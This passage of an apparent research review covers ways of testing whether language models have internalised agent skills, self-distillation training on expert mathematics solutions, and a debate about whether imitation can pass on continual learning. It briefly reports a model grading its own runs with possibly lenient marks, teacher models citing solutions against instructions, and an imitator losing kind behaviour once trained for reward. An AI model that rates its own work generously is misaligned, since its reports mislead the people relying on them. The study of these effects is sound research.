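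There is also a reasonable case for using the gain, which *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) reports as "Skill Lift", the difference between paired runs. One can argue that a score mixes the quality of the skill, the strength of the agent and the leniency of the judge, and that subtracting one run's score from the other's removes much of the last two. Wang and colleagues accept this for ranking skills, but reply that testing whether a model has learned something requires measuring the agent's strength on the task. This answers the point about strength but not the one about leniency, which inflates U just as it inflates A.

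Some researchers who use the gain already interpret it cautiously. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, retire skills during training when their contribution becomes negligible. They write that such a skill may have been internalised, or may have become redundant, noisy or obsolete.

### When to trust a high unaided score

A model may score well without a skill because the task doesn't need it. The validity gate is meant to catch this. It accepts a task only if at least one of the three other models gains more than 0.1 from the skill on the same items:

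max (A_w − U_w) > 0.1, taken over the other models w

Suppose Qwen3.6-27B scores 0.9 without the skill. That score counts as evidence that Qwen has the ability only if the skill improves another model's score, for example from 0.4 to 0.8, because the skill then evidently supplies something useful for the task.

Of the 1,165 tasks with usable scores, 844 passed the gate. But of the 424 tasks on which Qwen scored at least 0.8 unaided, only 223 (52.6 per cent) passed. Nearly half of the scores that looked like internalised skills therefore came from tasks on which no other model benefited.

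Some of these tasks may have been good. If all four models had already learned the skill a task required, none would gain from it, and the gate would reject the task. The gate therefore can't distinguish a task that is too easy from one that requires a skill every model has learned. Wang and colleagues recommend including a weaker model to reduce this problem.

The gate also can't show that every item on the list needs the skill. Even in the accepted tasks, all four models passed 10 per cent of the capability items in every run without help. One of these items required a TypeScript program to avoid the catch-all type "any". The skill states this rule, but the models follow it without being given the skill.

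The full procedure for one skill and one model is as follows:

1. Run the model three times without the skill and calculate U.
2. If U is within 0.2 of the 0.8 threshold, add two more tasks with one run each, and use the average of the three tasks.
3. If U is at least 0.8, check whether another model gains from the skill. If one does, retire the skill, but keep the option of restoring it. If none does, write a new task and start again. If the new task also fails the check, keep the skill without reaching a verdict.
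4. If U is below 0.4, run the model with the skill. If A is also below 0.4, keep the skill and flag it for repair.

In all other cases, the library keeps the skill.

### One task says little about a skill

Step 2 adds tasks because the choice of task affects the result far more than chance differences between runs do. Wang and colleagues measured reliability on a scale where 1 means a repeat measurement would reproduce the differences between skills perfectly. U had a reliability of 0.90 over repeated runs of one task, but only 0.41 over two different tasks for the same skill.

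The reason is in the sources of variation. The researchers estimate a variance of 0.046 for lasting differences between skills, 0.053 for the task and 0.036 for the individual run. With t tasks and r runs of each, the reliability across tasks is

0.046 / (0.046 + 0.053/t + 0.036/(tr))

Running one task three times gives 0.41, which matches the measured figure. Unlimited runs of the same task would raise this to only 0.46, but running three tasks once each would give 0.61. We can therefore learn much more about a skill from three runs if each uses a different task. In a pilot, results on the extra tasks agreed better when the tasks came from the same batch, so the conditions under which a model writes the tasks also matter.

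The gain was even less reliable, at 0.15 across tasks. A model that is generally good at the kind of work a skill covers tends to have a high A and a high U on any task for that skill. Subtracting one from the other removes this stable part of the scores and leaves mostly the effects of the particular task and run.

The verdicts show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues compared each rule's verdicts on two tasks using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The level rule scored 0.42 and the ASSAY threshold 0.23. The interval for the difference runs from 0.01 to 0.38, so the level rule's advantage could be very small. With the floor on A, the gain rule scored 0.47. None of these figures is high, and the level rule's verdict changed between tasks for about a quarter of the skills.

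A verdict for one model also doesn't reliably predict the verdict for another. The level rule's verdict differed between any two of the four models for 14 to 23 per cent of skills, whereas repeating a single model's runs changed the verdict for only 5 to 9 per cent. Across all four models, 37 per cent of skills received conflicting verdicts. A stronger model's success doesn't determine the verdict for a weaker one, and the models' overall strength explained almost none of the variation.

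### Deleting the skills from a benchmark

Wang and colleagues then tested the effect of retiring skills based on these verdicts. They wrote a new task for each of the 200 skills in SkillsBench and used the results to decide which skills to retire. After they excluded tasks that gave away an answer or failed the validity gate, 59 skills remained. For each retirement rule, they deleted the skills retired under it and ran Qwen3.6-27B on 81 of the benchmark's own tasks.

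| Skills deleted | Number | Benchmark tasks affected | Reward lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with U of at least 0.8 | 18 | 17 | −0.2 (−2.7 to 2.4) |
| Those with a gain within 0.10 of zero | 31 | 25 | 0.6 (−1.7 to 3.1) |
| All skills in the benchmark | 200 | All with skills | 19.1 (11.3 to 27.0) |

The two rules agreed on only ten skills, yet neither caused a detectable loss, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Deleting every skill lowered the score by 19.1 points, so the benchmark can detect a large loss, but it is much less sensitive to a few deletions. The level rule affected only 17 tasks, and an average loss of up to 11 points on those tasks would still fit the results.

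The gain rule retired 31 skills, mostly because of how it counted success. Following ASSAY, the researchers scored each run as pass or fail, and a pass required full marks on every item. If a task has ten independent items and the model has an 80 per cent chance of passing each, it gets full marks in only about 11 per cent of runs. For 28 of the 31 skills, no run got full marks with or without the skill, so both pass rates were zero and the rule retired the skill. Yet on these tasks the model passed an average of 56 per cent of the capability items without the skills, and the skills raised its scores.

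Deleting those 28 skills may have done some damage that the benchmark was too small to show. Deleting uncovered skills should cause little loss for a simpler reason, which is that they give the model little or no help. The harm Wang and colleagues describe is instead that the library records an ability as learned when the model doesn't have it, and nobody is prompted to repair the skill. This is a serious error for anyone who wants to know what a model has learned, though it may matter little to someone who just wants a smaller library.

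### A model that marks its own work

Qwen3.6-27B judged every run in the main audit, including its own. To check for favouritism, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash mark 444 of Qwen's unaided runs again. The two judges agreed on retirement for 91.4 per cent of them. Where they disagreed, neither was much more likely to favour retirement.

Claude Opus 5.5 then checked 99 marks on items from runs near the 0.8 threshold, without seeing Qwen's marks. It judged that 9 per cent of the full marks it could assess were unsupported by the evidence, or 15 per cent including full marks for items the model had only partly met. Wang and colleagues estimate that the unsupported marks raise U near the threshold by about 0.1, so some skills that the level rule retires may have a true score nearer 0.7.

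Two other papers give reasons to take this problem seriously. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that a model's ability to judge answers without a reference is limited by its ability to solve the task itself. This limit may matter less for Qwen, which had a list of items to check. *The Blind Curator* (2026) warns that a biased judge can stop agents from retiring skills that have failed. Generous marking would have the opposite effect under the level rule, because it would raise U and the rule would then retire skills that the model still needs.

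The invented tasks are another weakness. Shaposhnikov and colleagues found that strong models completed nearly all of their generated tasks even without skills, and that harder tasks were difficult to generate automatically. Wang and colleagues discarded easy tasks, but this skewed the sample. When they wrote new tasks for 115 of the discarded skills and kept the easy ones, Qwen scored at least 0.8 unaided on 69.6 per cent of those skills, compared with 40.4 per cent of the skills they had retained. Correcting for this lowers the estimated share of uncovered skills in the library from 8.6 to 7.0 per cent. The ASSAY threshold still removes about the same share of the uncovered skills, 57.2 per cent.

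Tasks from people who do the work, with automatic checks, would avoid both problems. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) takes this approach in materials science and biology, but only its design has been published so far.

### Recorded demonstrations and the origin of an ability

The audit covers only written skills. Each includes a statement of what it teaches, so the researchers can pick out the items that depend on the skill. A recording of someone driving has no such statement, so before calculating U, an engineer would have to decide which parts of the driving count as the lesson, such as braking early for a bend, and which any competent driver would do anyway.

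A high U also doesn't show where an ability came from. Qwen may have trained on the skill itself or on similar advice, or it may work out the method from general knowledge.

*SkillGym* (2026) compares a model before and after training on successful attempts made with skills. The trained model scored 26.8 per cent without skills, while the original scored 23.3 per cent with them. Skills still improved the trained model's score further. This is evidence that the training taught the model something, but the practice may have helped rather than the skills. The control that Liu and colleagues used on ALFWorld, a copy of the model trained on the same number of successful attempts made without skills, would help to separate the two.

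## Training on expert solutions to mathematics problems

A written skill includes a statement of what it teaches, but a solution to a mathematics problem usually doesn't. Suppose the problem is to find the last digit of 7 to the power 2026. An expert might write, "The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat every four, and 2026 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is 9." A model could say 9 after learning only the answer, but if it learned the method, it could also find the last digit of 3 to the power 2027, which is 7.

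Expert solutions would be most useful for problems that a model never solves. The model can't learn from these problems through reinforcement learning, because every attempt fails and gets the same reward. An expert's solution might provide an approach that the model can't find by trial and error.

### Why copying an expert can make a model worse

*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with seven billion weights, did worse on new problems after it was fine-tuned on expert solutions.

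They attribute this to how experts write. Experts leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. The solution above, for example, doesn't list the last digits (7, 9, 3, 1) or explain why they repeat. A language model does much of its working in the text it writes, so if it learns to skip those steps, it loses working that it needs. A reasoning model also often tries an approach, checks it and turns back, and training on experts' finished arguments can suppress those habits.

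The training results fit this explanation. Models that copied the solutions did very well on the training problems but worse than the untrained model on new ones, so they had learned something that didn't carry over.

### Having the model rewrite the solution

Mendes and colleagues propose Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), which starts with a form of context distillation. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, has the expert's solution in its prompt and must solve the problem as if for the first time, showing every step. The student then trains on this working without the expert's solution in its prompt. With Qwen2.5, the teacher's solutions were about four times as long as the expert's.

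Reasoning models were harder to use as teachers. They kept mentioning the solution after the researchers had told them not to, as Liu and colleagues' agents did with written skills. They also checked their work less, presumably because they already had the answer. For these models, the teacher and student wrote the working together:

1. The student, without the solution, proposes the next token.
2. The teacher, with the solution, accepts the token if it gives it a probability of at least 0.8.
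3. Otherwise, the teacher chooses the next token itself.

The resulting text stays closer to what the model would write alone, while the teacher keeps it following the expert's approach. The researchers stopped after 256 tokens, less than a page, because a reasoning model's full working can run to tens of thousands. The models therefore usually trained on only the beginning of an argument.

### Penalising shortcuts

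A teacher that already has the answer may not derive it properly. It might write "the last digits repeat, so the answer is 9", which doesn't help a student who doesn't know the answer. To discourage this, Mendes and colleagues use another frozen copy of the model, which sees the final answer and a list of intermediate results but none of the reasoning between them. In the example, its prompt would contain little more than the numbers 9, 4 and 2. This copy tends to jump from one result to the next.

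Training then minimises

D(student, teacher) − γ × D(student, shortcut copy)

where D measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the other copy's. It is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all possible tokens, where q is the student's probability and p is the other copy's. The researchers set γ to 0.1, so imitating the teacher matters much more than avoiding the shortcut copy.

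Suppose the next step is either to list the powers or to jump to the answer. The teacher lists them with a probability of 0.6, and the shortcut copy with a probability of 0.1. The student's loss is lowest when it lists them with a probability of 0.6 without the penalty, or about 0.67 with it. If the shortcut copy also had a probability of 0.6, the student's best probability would stay at 0.6 even with the penalty. The penalty therefore favours whatever the teacher does because it has the expert's reasoning and not just the results. This should include the expert's insight but may also include the expert's wording.

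### What DAIL improved

Each model trained on one of two sets of problems, both with fewer than 1,000 problems. Qwen2.5 trained on 417 AIME problems from 1985 to 2023 that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts, with solutions written by members of an online mathematics community. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, trained on 669 Olympiad proofs from the website of Evan Chen, who coaches the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Proofs have no final answer for a program to check, so ordinary reinforcement learning can't use them.

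The table shows Qwen2.5's results on new problems, as percentages. "One attempt" is the average success rate, and "128 attempts" is the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 128 tries. GRPO is reinforcement learning on the same 417 problems.

| Test | Model | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (60 problems) | Untrained | 9.8 | 51.7 |
| | GRPO | 9.0 | 53.3 |
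| | DAIL | 8.8 | 63.3 |
| BeyondAIME (100 harder problems) | Untrained | 4.1 | 41.0 |
| | GRPO | 4.2 | 40.0 |
| | DAIL | 4.3 | 46.0 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (400 Olympiad problems) | Untrained | 6.8 | 33.5 |
| | GRPO | 7.7 | 32.8 |
| | DAIL | 6.4 | 37.8 |

With DAIL, the model solved more problems at least once, but its average attempt was no better. It solved seven more problems on AIME, five more on BeyondAIME and about 17 more on IMO-AnswerBench. The paper's abstract claims gains of up to 31 per cent over 128 attempts, but the largest gain in these results is 11.6 points, or 22 per cent of the untrained model's score.

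Mendes and colleagues argue that success over many attempts matters more on problems this hard, and they used this measure to choose γ. But the measure can improve when a model merely varies its answers more. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 128 attempts about 12 per cent of the time. Guessing is less likely to explain the improvement on BeyondAIME, where answers have no upper limit.

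After training, the reasoning models needed half as many tokens to reach about the same 128-attempt scores. The researchers cut off the models' working at between 512 and 4,096 tokens, far fewer than such models normally use. The result therefore shows that the models reached correct answers sooner, but not that they could solve harder problems without a token limit. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, Qwen3's average success rate changed by less than one point in either direction.

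#### Which parts of the method mattered

Mendes and colleagues removed parts of the method and retested Qwen2.5 on BeyondAIME. Over 128 attempts, it solved 46 per cent of the problems with the full method, 44 per cent without the penalty for shortcuts, and 38.1 per cent when it trained to imitate the shortcut copy. The penalty added only two problems out of 100. Having the teacher and student write together helped Qwen3-8B but slightly reduced the gain for Qwen2.5.

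The starting model also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker at mathematics, solved 24 per cent of BeyondAIME both before and after training. A Llama model that had already been trained on R1's working improved from 45 to 57 per cent with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

The researchers tested whether the expert's reasoning was necessary by trying an older method, STaR rationalisation, in which the model gets only the final answer and writes its own justification. Training on these justifications made the model worse. This suggests that the rest of the expert's solution matters, but the comparison is confounded because STaR used ordinary training without the penalty for shortcuts.

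The expert can also be another model. In another comparison, the researchers trained a model on the same amount of working from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. With the 4,096-token limit, the trained model scored 55 per cent over 128 attempts, against 49 per cent for DAIL, although DAIL did better with the shortest limit.

A more direct test of whether the model learned from the expert's method would be to repeat the full procedure with each problem paired with the solution to a different problem. If the gains remained, the content of the correct solution couldn't explain them. Researchers have run this control on a closely related training method.

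### Grading an attempt with the solution in view

DAIL trains the student on text prepared in advance. In on-policy self-distillation, the student trains on its own attempts:

1. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model with the solution in its prompt, reads the attempt. At each token, it gives the probability of every possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the cycle repeats with new attempts.

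If the student writes that the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat every three powers, a teacher with the solution should give "four" a much higher probability at that point than the student did. Training then makes "four" more likely. The teacher's grade is only the difference between its probabilities and the student's, without any explicit mark that the step is wrong.

*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) gives three reasons for the method's popularity. The student gets feedback at every token instead of one reward per attempt. The teacher needs no extra training because it has the same weights as the student. As with DAgger, the feedback covers situations the student encounters.

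The teacher also has privileged information, like the driver who could see a tail light that the learner couldn't. The teacher may favour "9" because the solution contains it, which doesn't teach the student how to find the last digit of another number. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, argues that privileged information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, since the student may memorise it. It cites an experiment in which privileged information lowered reasoning models' accuracy by up to 17 per cent of their original score.

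Mendes and colleagues tried an on-policy version of DAIL, but it learned extremely slowly on their small set of difficult problems. Other groups have reported gains from on-policy self-distillation, but in the usual set-up for mathematics the teacher has an advantage besides seeing the solution. Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write long working before answering, and typically the teacher has it on while the student has it off. The student could therefore improve by learning to think at length, even if the teacher had no solution.

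### Removing or swapping the solution

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues tested these explanations separately in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (2026). They trained students on mathematics problems from OpenThoughts, a public collection with a reference solution for each problem. They gave the teacher the right solution, no solution or the solution to a different problem, and turned its thinking on or off. The student always trained with thinking off.

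The researchers repeated each experiment four times and tested the students on three competitions: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-8B.

| Teacher | Solution the teacher saw | Test with thinking off | Test with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | – | 19.3 | 63.1 |
| Thinking on | Right one | 33.1 | 65.0 |
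| | None | 44.6 | 65.3 |
| | Unrelated | 33.2 | 65.1 |
| Thinking off | Right one | 19.5 | 64.6 |
| | None | 20.4 | 64.5 |
| | Unrelated | 19.1 | 64.9 |

With a thinking teacher, providing the right solution raised the student's thinking-off score by 13.8 points. The score rose just as much with an unrelated solution and much more with no solution, so the 13.8-point gain is not evidence that the student learned from the solution. When the teacher's thinking was also off, the student hardly improved.

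The results were similar for other sizes of Qwen3. Across 18 combinations of model, teacher and test, the right solution gave the best average only three times, each time by less than a point. Turning on the teacher's thinking raised the thinking-off scores by 7.6 to 28.9 points.

After training with a thinking teacher, the students wrote answers 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as before. Up to 69.9 per cent of the answers contained a marker that ends a block of thinking, although thinking was off. These students had apparently learned to use their existing thinking habits in the mode meant to work without them.

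Adhinarta and colleagues chose the checkpoint (saved copy of the model) that scored best on the same competitions used for testing, which makes all the trained students look somewhat better than they were. This can't explain the 11.5-point gain from removing the solution, but it makes the smaller gains of 1.4 to 2.2 points, measured with thinking turned on, hard to interpret.

They also compared the direction in which each method changed the weights with the direction that would most increase the reward on new problems. At the start of training, the weight changes from all 24 versions of on-policy self-distillation they tried on Qwen3 pointed slightly away from the direction that would most increase the reward. Some of those versions still greatly improved the thinking-off scores, so this measure is a poor guide to how much a student will gain.

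The study's finding about overfitting concerns Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a related method for code in which the teacher sees a successful attempt and error messages. The method was originally tested on the same programming problems used for training. When Adhinarta and colleagues held out half the problems, the method lowered three models' accuracy on the held-out half by 0.5 to 9.9 points, while GRPO raised it by 2.6 to 4.9 points. For mathematics, they attribute the gains mainly to the transfer of thinking habits.

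### What the teacher can do with the solution

An unrelated solution might do as well as the right one because the teacher ignores both. Qiu and Agarwal (2026, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*) ruled this out by testing the teacher before any training. They started with 2,242 of the hardest problems in MATH, a standard collection, and kept only those that each model had failed in all 12 attempts. The teacher then made four new attempts at each problem under each condition, with thinking on. The table shows the percentage of valid solutions.

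| Model | Problems | Problem alone | With an unrelated solution | With the right solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 111 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 58.6 |

The right solution helped greatly, while an unrelated one made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the teacher used the solution's content, even though there were only 35 problems for the largest model.

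A teacher that uses the supplied solution can end up copying it. Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, compared 219 pairs of answers without being told which answer in each pair came from the teacher with the solution. In 105 pairs, it confirmed that the answer written without the solution was wrong and the other was right. Of these 105 correct answers, 35 (33.3 per cent) closely reproduced the supplied solution. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 48 (45.7 per cent) to be self-contained, meaning that they justified their own reasoning. The remaining answers relied in other ways on steps that they didn't justify.

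The proportions were very different on OpenThoughts, where four of 40 confirmed improvements (10 per cent) closely reproduced the solution and 35 (87.5 per cent) were self-contained. So how much a teacher copies seems to depend on the problems. All these figures describe answers the teacher wrote with the solution in its prompt, so they don't measure how much the student memorised.

Qiu and Agarwal also tested whether the teacher could detect mistakes. They had it continue 50 unfinished attempts per model, each containing an error. When given the correct solution, it repaired or abandoned the error and finished correctly in 74.5 to 88.5 per cent of cases, at least 22.5 percentage points more often than when given only the problem. But when asked whether an unfinished attempt contained an error, the teacher with the solution flagged only 13 to 25.5 per cent of the 200 faulty attempts per model.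 It could evidently reach the right answer without locating the student's mistake, perhaps by solving the problem again from the solution.

On-policy self-distillation uses the teacher's probabilities rather than its verdicts, so training can still work when the teacher fails to flag an error. Qiu and Agarwal checked whether the teacher's probabilities differed more from the student's on wrong attempts than on right ones. In most cases, the size of the difference distinguished wrong attempts from right ones little better than chance. However, averaging over 512 tokens could hide a useful signal at a few important steps.

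### How much of the solution reaches the student

Qiu and Agarwal then trained students on 3,200 OpenThoughts problems using a thinking teacher, with or without the right solution. They tested the students on 153 problems from five competitions, with 12 attempts at each problem and three training runs per condition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the students' thinking off.

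| Model | Untrained | Teacher had the solution | Teacher had only the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.7 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.1 | 28.7 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 36.1 | 44.7 |

For the two larger models, giving the teacher the solution reduced the gain, as in Adhinarta and colleagues' experiment. Early in training, students whose teacher had the solution scored one or two points higher than the others, but both groups were below the untrained model at that point. Qiu and Agarwal call the effect "reasoning arbitrage" because the model's thinking mode improves its faster mode.

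When both teacher and student have thinking on, they are identical except that the teacher sees the solution, so any learning has to come from the solution. In that setting, models trained with the standard method ended up scoring lower than the untrained model at all three sizes. A variant called Purified OPSD scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained model. It reduces the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the training target close to what the model would do with only the problem. Qiu and Agarwal consider this evidence that solutions can help, but their main results don't include the same variant with an unrelated solution, which could show whether the content of the right solution was responsible for the gain.

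Learning to predict good steps also didn't guarantee that the student would use them. In a small pilot, Qiu and Agarwal trained students on verified corrections to earlier mistakes. The students gave higher probabilities to corrections for new problems, but they recovered from errors no more often than students trained the standard way. The pilot held out only 20 to 25 questions per model, and the models already answered about 90 per cent of them correctly, leaving little room for improvement.

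The transfer of a thinking mode can't explain DAIL's results with Qwen2.5, which isn't a reasoning model. It is also unlikely to explain the results with Qwen3, because the researchers trained and tested those models with thinking on. But the lack of a control with unrelated solutions matters more given these audits, which show that a teacher can depend heavily on a solution while its student gains nothing from it.

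### Giving the teacher the structure of the solution

If the details of a solution mislead the student, the teacher might do better without those details. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of privileged information and found that the useful kinds offered more than a correct solution, for example strategies that addressed the student's mistakes. The tests used agent tasks, not mathematics problems.

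For mathematics, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, propose giving the teacher a description of how the problem is solved. They base it on the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in 1972 described problem solving as a search for a path from a starting point to a goal. For the power of 7, the description might look like this:

- **Initial state:** the number 7 to the power 2026.
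- **Goal:** its last digit.
- **Constraint:** only the last digit of each product affects the next one.
- **Path:** multiply repeatedly by 7 until a last digit recurs, which gives the length of the cycle. Then divide the exponent by that length and use the remainder to find the position in the cycle.

Each step in the path records the operation, the conditions for using it, what it changes and the resulting state. The description leaves out the final answer and much of the arithmetic. Before training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, extracts the description from the full solution. The rest of on-policy self-distillation stays the same, and the student never receives the description.

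Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenThoughts problems and tested them on the same three competitions as Adhinarta and colleagues. The middle columns of the table show the average percentage of correct answers, with the best checkpoint chosen separately for each competition. The last column shows the difference between the two methods when each used a single checkpoint for all three competitions.

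| Model | Untrained | Full solution | Structure | Structure minus full solution, one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.7 | 41.1 | 43.1 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.8 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3 | 63.6 | 65.4 | +0.7 |

Training on structure beats training on the full solution by about two points at every size when a separate checkpoint is chosen for each competition, but the average advantage disappears when one checkpoint is used for all of them. The last column is the better guide because a user has to choose one checkpoint without knowing the test results.

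The structure did make students less likely to cite a solution they didn't have. They did so in 0.4 per cent of answers to new problems, compared with 2.2 per cent after training with full solutions.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a version of the unrelated-solution control on the 4B model. When the teacher was given the structure of a different problem, the student scored 61.8 per cent, the same as the untrained model and 2.6 points below the 64.4 per cent it scored when the teacher had the right structure. When the teacher had the right steps in an incoherent order, the student scored 62.2 per cent. This is better evidence that content matters than Adhinarta and colleagues found for full solutions. But these scores again use the best checkpoint for each competition. With a single checkpoint, training with the right structure improved on the untrained 4B model by only 0.4 points, so the 2.6-point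 difference may come largely from the choice of checkpoint.

The doubts about thinking modes apply only in part. The paper doesn't state which modes the teacher and student used, but the untrained scores are close to those that Adhinarta and colleagues obtained with thinking on, so the large gains seen with thinking off can't explain the results. However, Adhinarta and colleagues also found small gains with thinking on, whichever solution the teacher had. The best version improved the three model sizes by 7.4, 0.8 and 2.2 points. With a single checkpoint, Zhao and colleagues' method produced a similar pattern of gains, at 5.3, 0.4 and 1.1 points, so much of the improvement may have little to do with the structure.

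The larger model that extracts the structure may also help the student by adding reasoning of its own. The student would then be learning partly from that model and not only from the solution's author. The paper also doesn't say that people wrote the OpenThoughts solutions. To separate these sources, researchers could use solutions known to come from people and have the larger model write a second set of descriptions from the problems alone. If students did equally well with both sets, the experts' solutions would have added nothing.

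## Whether imitation can pass on the ability to go on learning

An expert's solution to an Olympiad problem shows what the expert could do when they wrote it, but not the years of practice that made it possible. After even a few weeks of work on a hard problem, a person may think easily with ideas that meant nothing to them at the start. A model trained on the expert's solutions may learn to solve problems as the expert does now, but that wouldn't mean it could keep improving as the expert would.

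*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of the subject, defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models can't do this. Their weights are fixed, so they retain nothing from one conversation to the next unless they have saved notes. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that researchers now largely treat the problem as a matter of managing what goes into the model's context, the text available to it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that managing context can't replace changing the weights, and that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitating someone who does.

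### Copying a player and copying how it improves

Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. A longer prompt or a better notebook helps track information. But he argues that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert. His examples of real continual learning are AlphaZero, the human brain and the deep Q-network, which learns Atari games by trial and error. Each has a way of choosing the next action and a rule for permanently changing itself so that later actions are better.

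Suppose a transformer trains on a recording of a deep Q-network playing the Atari game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million steps of improvement. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes predicts that it won't keep improving over the next ten million moves until it plays far better than anything in the recording. His argument has five steps:

1. The deep Q-network improves by changing its own weights as it plays.
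2. The transformer's weights are fixed, so only its internal activity can change during play.
3. To keep improving, the transformer would have to reproduce in that activity what the other network does by changing its weights millions of times, with later changes building on earlier ones.
4. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would find the deep Q-network's learning rule and run it. Training a transformer searches only among the things a transformer can compute, and Byrnes doesn't expect a good copy of the whole learning process to be among them.
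5. Engineers could write the learning rule themselves and run it, but the improvement would then come from that rule and not from imitation.

Byrnes's argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which he supports with a judgement about what is practical rather than a proof. He accepts that a transformer can imitate a small number of weight changes. The disagreement is about how many it can imitate and how far those changes can build on each other.

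He makes the same point about AlphaZero, whose finished play is much easier to copy than the process that made it strong. He proposes training AlphaZero by self-play until its chess rating reaches 2,500, about grandmaster level, and then stopping. The next step is to train a transformer on the full history of that improvement, freeze its weights, and see whether it can keep improving to 3,500. A player rated 1,000 points higher wins almost every game, so success would be easy to recognise.

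One critic replied that a future imitator could pass if it had the same game simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero. Another sketched how a language model might pass in Go. The model would write out a position with an estimated value for each of the 361 points on the board, write out the positions that might follow, and use these to correct its first estimates. It would then be trained on the corrected estimates. Byrnes had little objection to this second proposal, because the training changes the model's weights, which he says is necessary. Neither side offers results from the test.

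The debate grew partly out of a safety proposal, which assumed that a system that only imitates people is probably less dangerous than one that pursues rewards. Byrnes objects that if imitation doesn't pass on the ability to learn, engineers will have to add a separate learning system, and this could undo whatever made the imitator safe. In his example, a Pac-Man player first imitates people who are kind to the ghosts. If it then trains to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

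### The missing linear algebra

Byrnes's best-known illustration concerns linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Suppose we train a language model on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. Could the model answer difficult questions that the books don't answer, and develop the subject further?

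Byrnes predicts that imitation can't pass on the ability to go on learning. The concepts in a textbook depend on each other, so a sentence about eigenvectors means little to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix does. Over weeks of study, a person's brain changes, so a sentence that was gibberish in the first week makes sense in the fourth. Sending her notes back to herself in the first week wouldn't help much, because she would still have to do the learning.

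The model has to make sense of the books with the same weights every time. It produces each token by passing information through a fixed stack of layers. Later layers can use the results of earlier ones, but within a single pass, earlier layers can't use the results of later ones. Byrnes argues that if understanding eigenvectors takes more successive steps than the model has layers, the model will run out of layers before it understands them.

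### Writing as a way around the limit

The most direct reply is that a language model doesn't have to do everything in one pass. Each token it writes is fed back into the first layer, so a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. The model could work out what a matrix is, write a clear explanation, and build on that explanation when it gets to eigenvectors. It also keeps its internal activity from earlier text and uses it as it continues, so a good explanation could have much the same effect as a change to the weights.

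Byrnes answers that the model's notes only add more text to the books, and the model must still get from that longer textbook to a useful next token in a single pass. The books already contain explanations such as "a matrix is a linear transformation". If those didn't help, he sees no reason why the model's own version should. The chain of 100,000 layers also has a bottleneck, because the rich activity in the late layers has to be compressed into one token before the early layers can use it.

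The reply does show that the number of layers alone can't settle the matter. Byrnes himself accepts that a model could in principle carry out any computation by writing it down, even one it doesn't understand. Recchia's small model could do long division because it wrote out the steps, but it had already learned each step in training. A model that hadn't learned linear algebra would also have the steps it needs for the first chapters, since multiplying matrices takes only ordinary multiplication and addition. The argument about layers doesn't answer the harder question of whether the model could go on to use "eigenvector" as fluently as it uses "remainder", without unpacking the definition each time.

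Another reply is that reinforcement learning could train a model to write useful notes. A model that earns rewards over long tasks might learn which explanations its early layers can use quickly. It might write several versions of an explanation, detect when one isn't helping and try another. The critic who proposed this admits that current models are bad at this, that ordinary training on text may not produce the ability, and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to get it. But human progress in linear algebra was slow and messy too, and consisted largely of a handful of important ideas.

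Byrnes extends his claim to all training methods, including reinforcement learning. He thinks none of them can teach a model with fixed weights to do what millions of weight changes would do, again because in practice the only way to find out what a large learning process produces is to run it. This argument is weaker here than it was against imitation, because a model trained to take good notes wouldn't need to reproduce any particular learning process. It would only need to find its own way to build on what it has written.

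Others disagree with Byrnes and think the limit on successive steps comes from the transformer, so it would apply however the model was trained. They argue that a network carrying a very large internal state from each step to the next could use that state as a second set of weights. Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle but doubts that training would ever produce such a network, or that it would run at a reasonable cost.

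### Changing the weights after all

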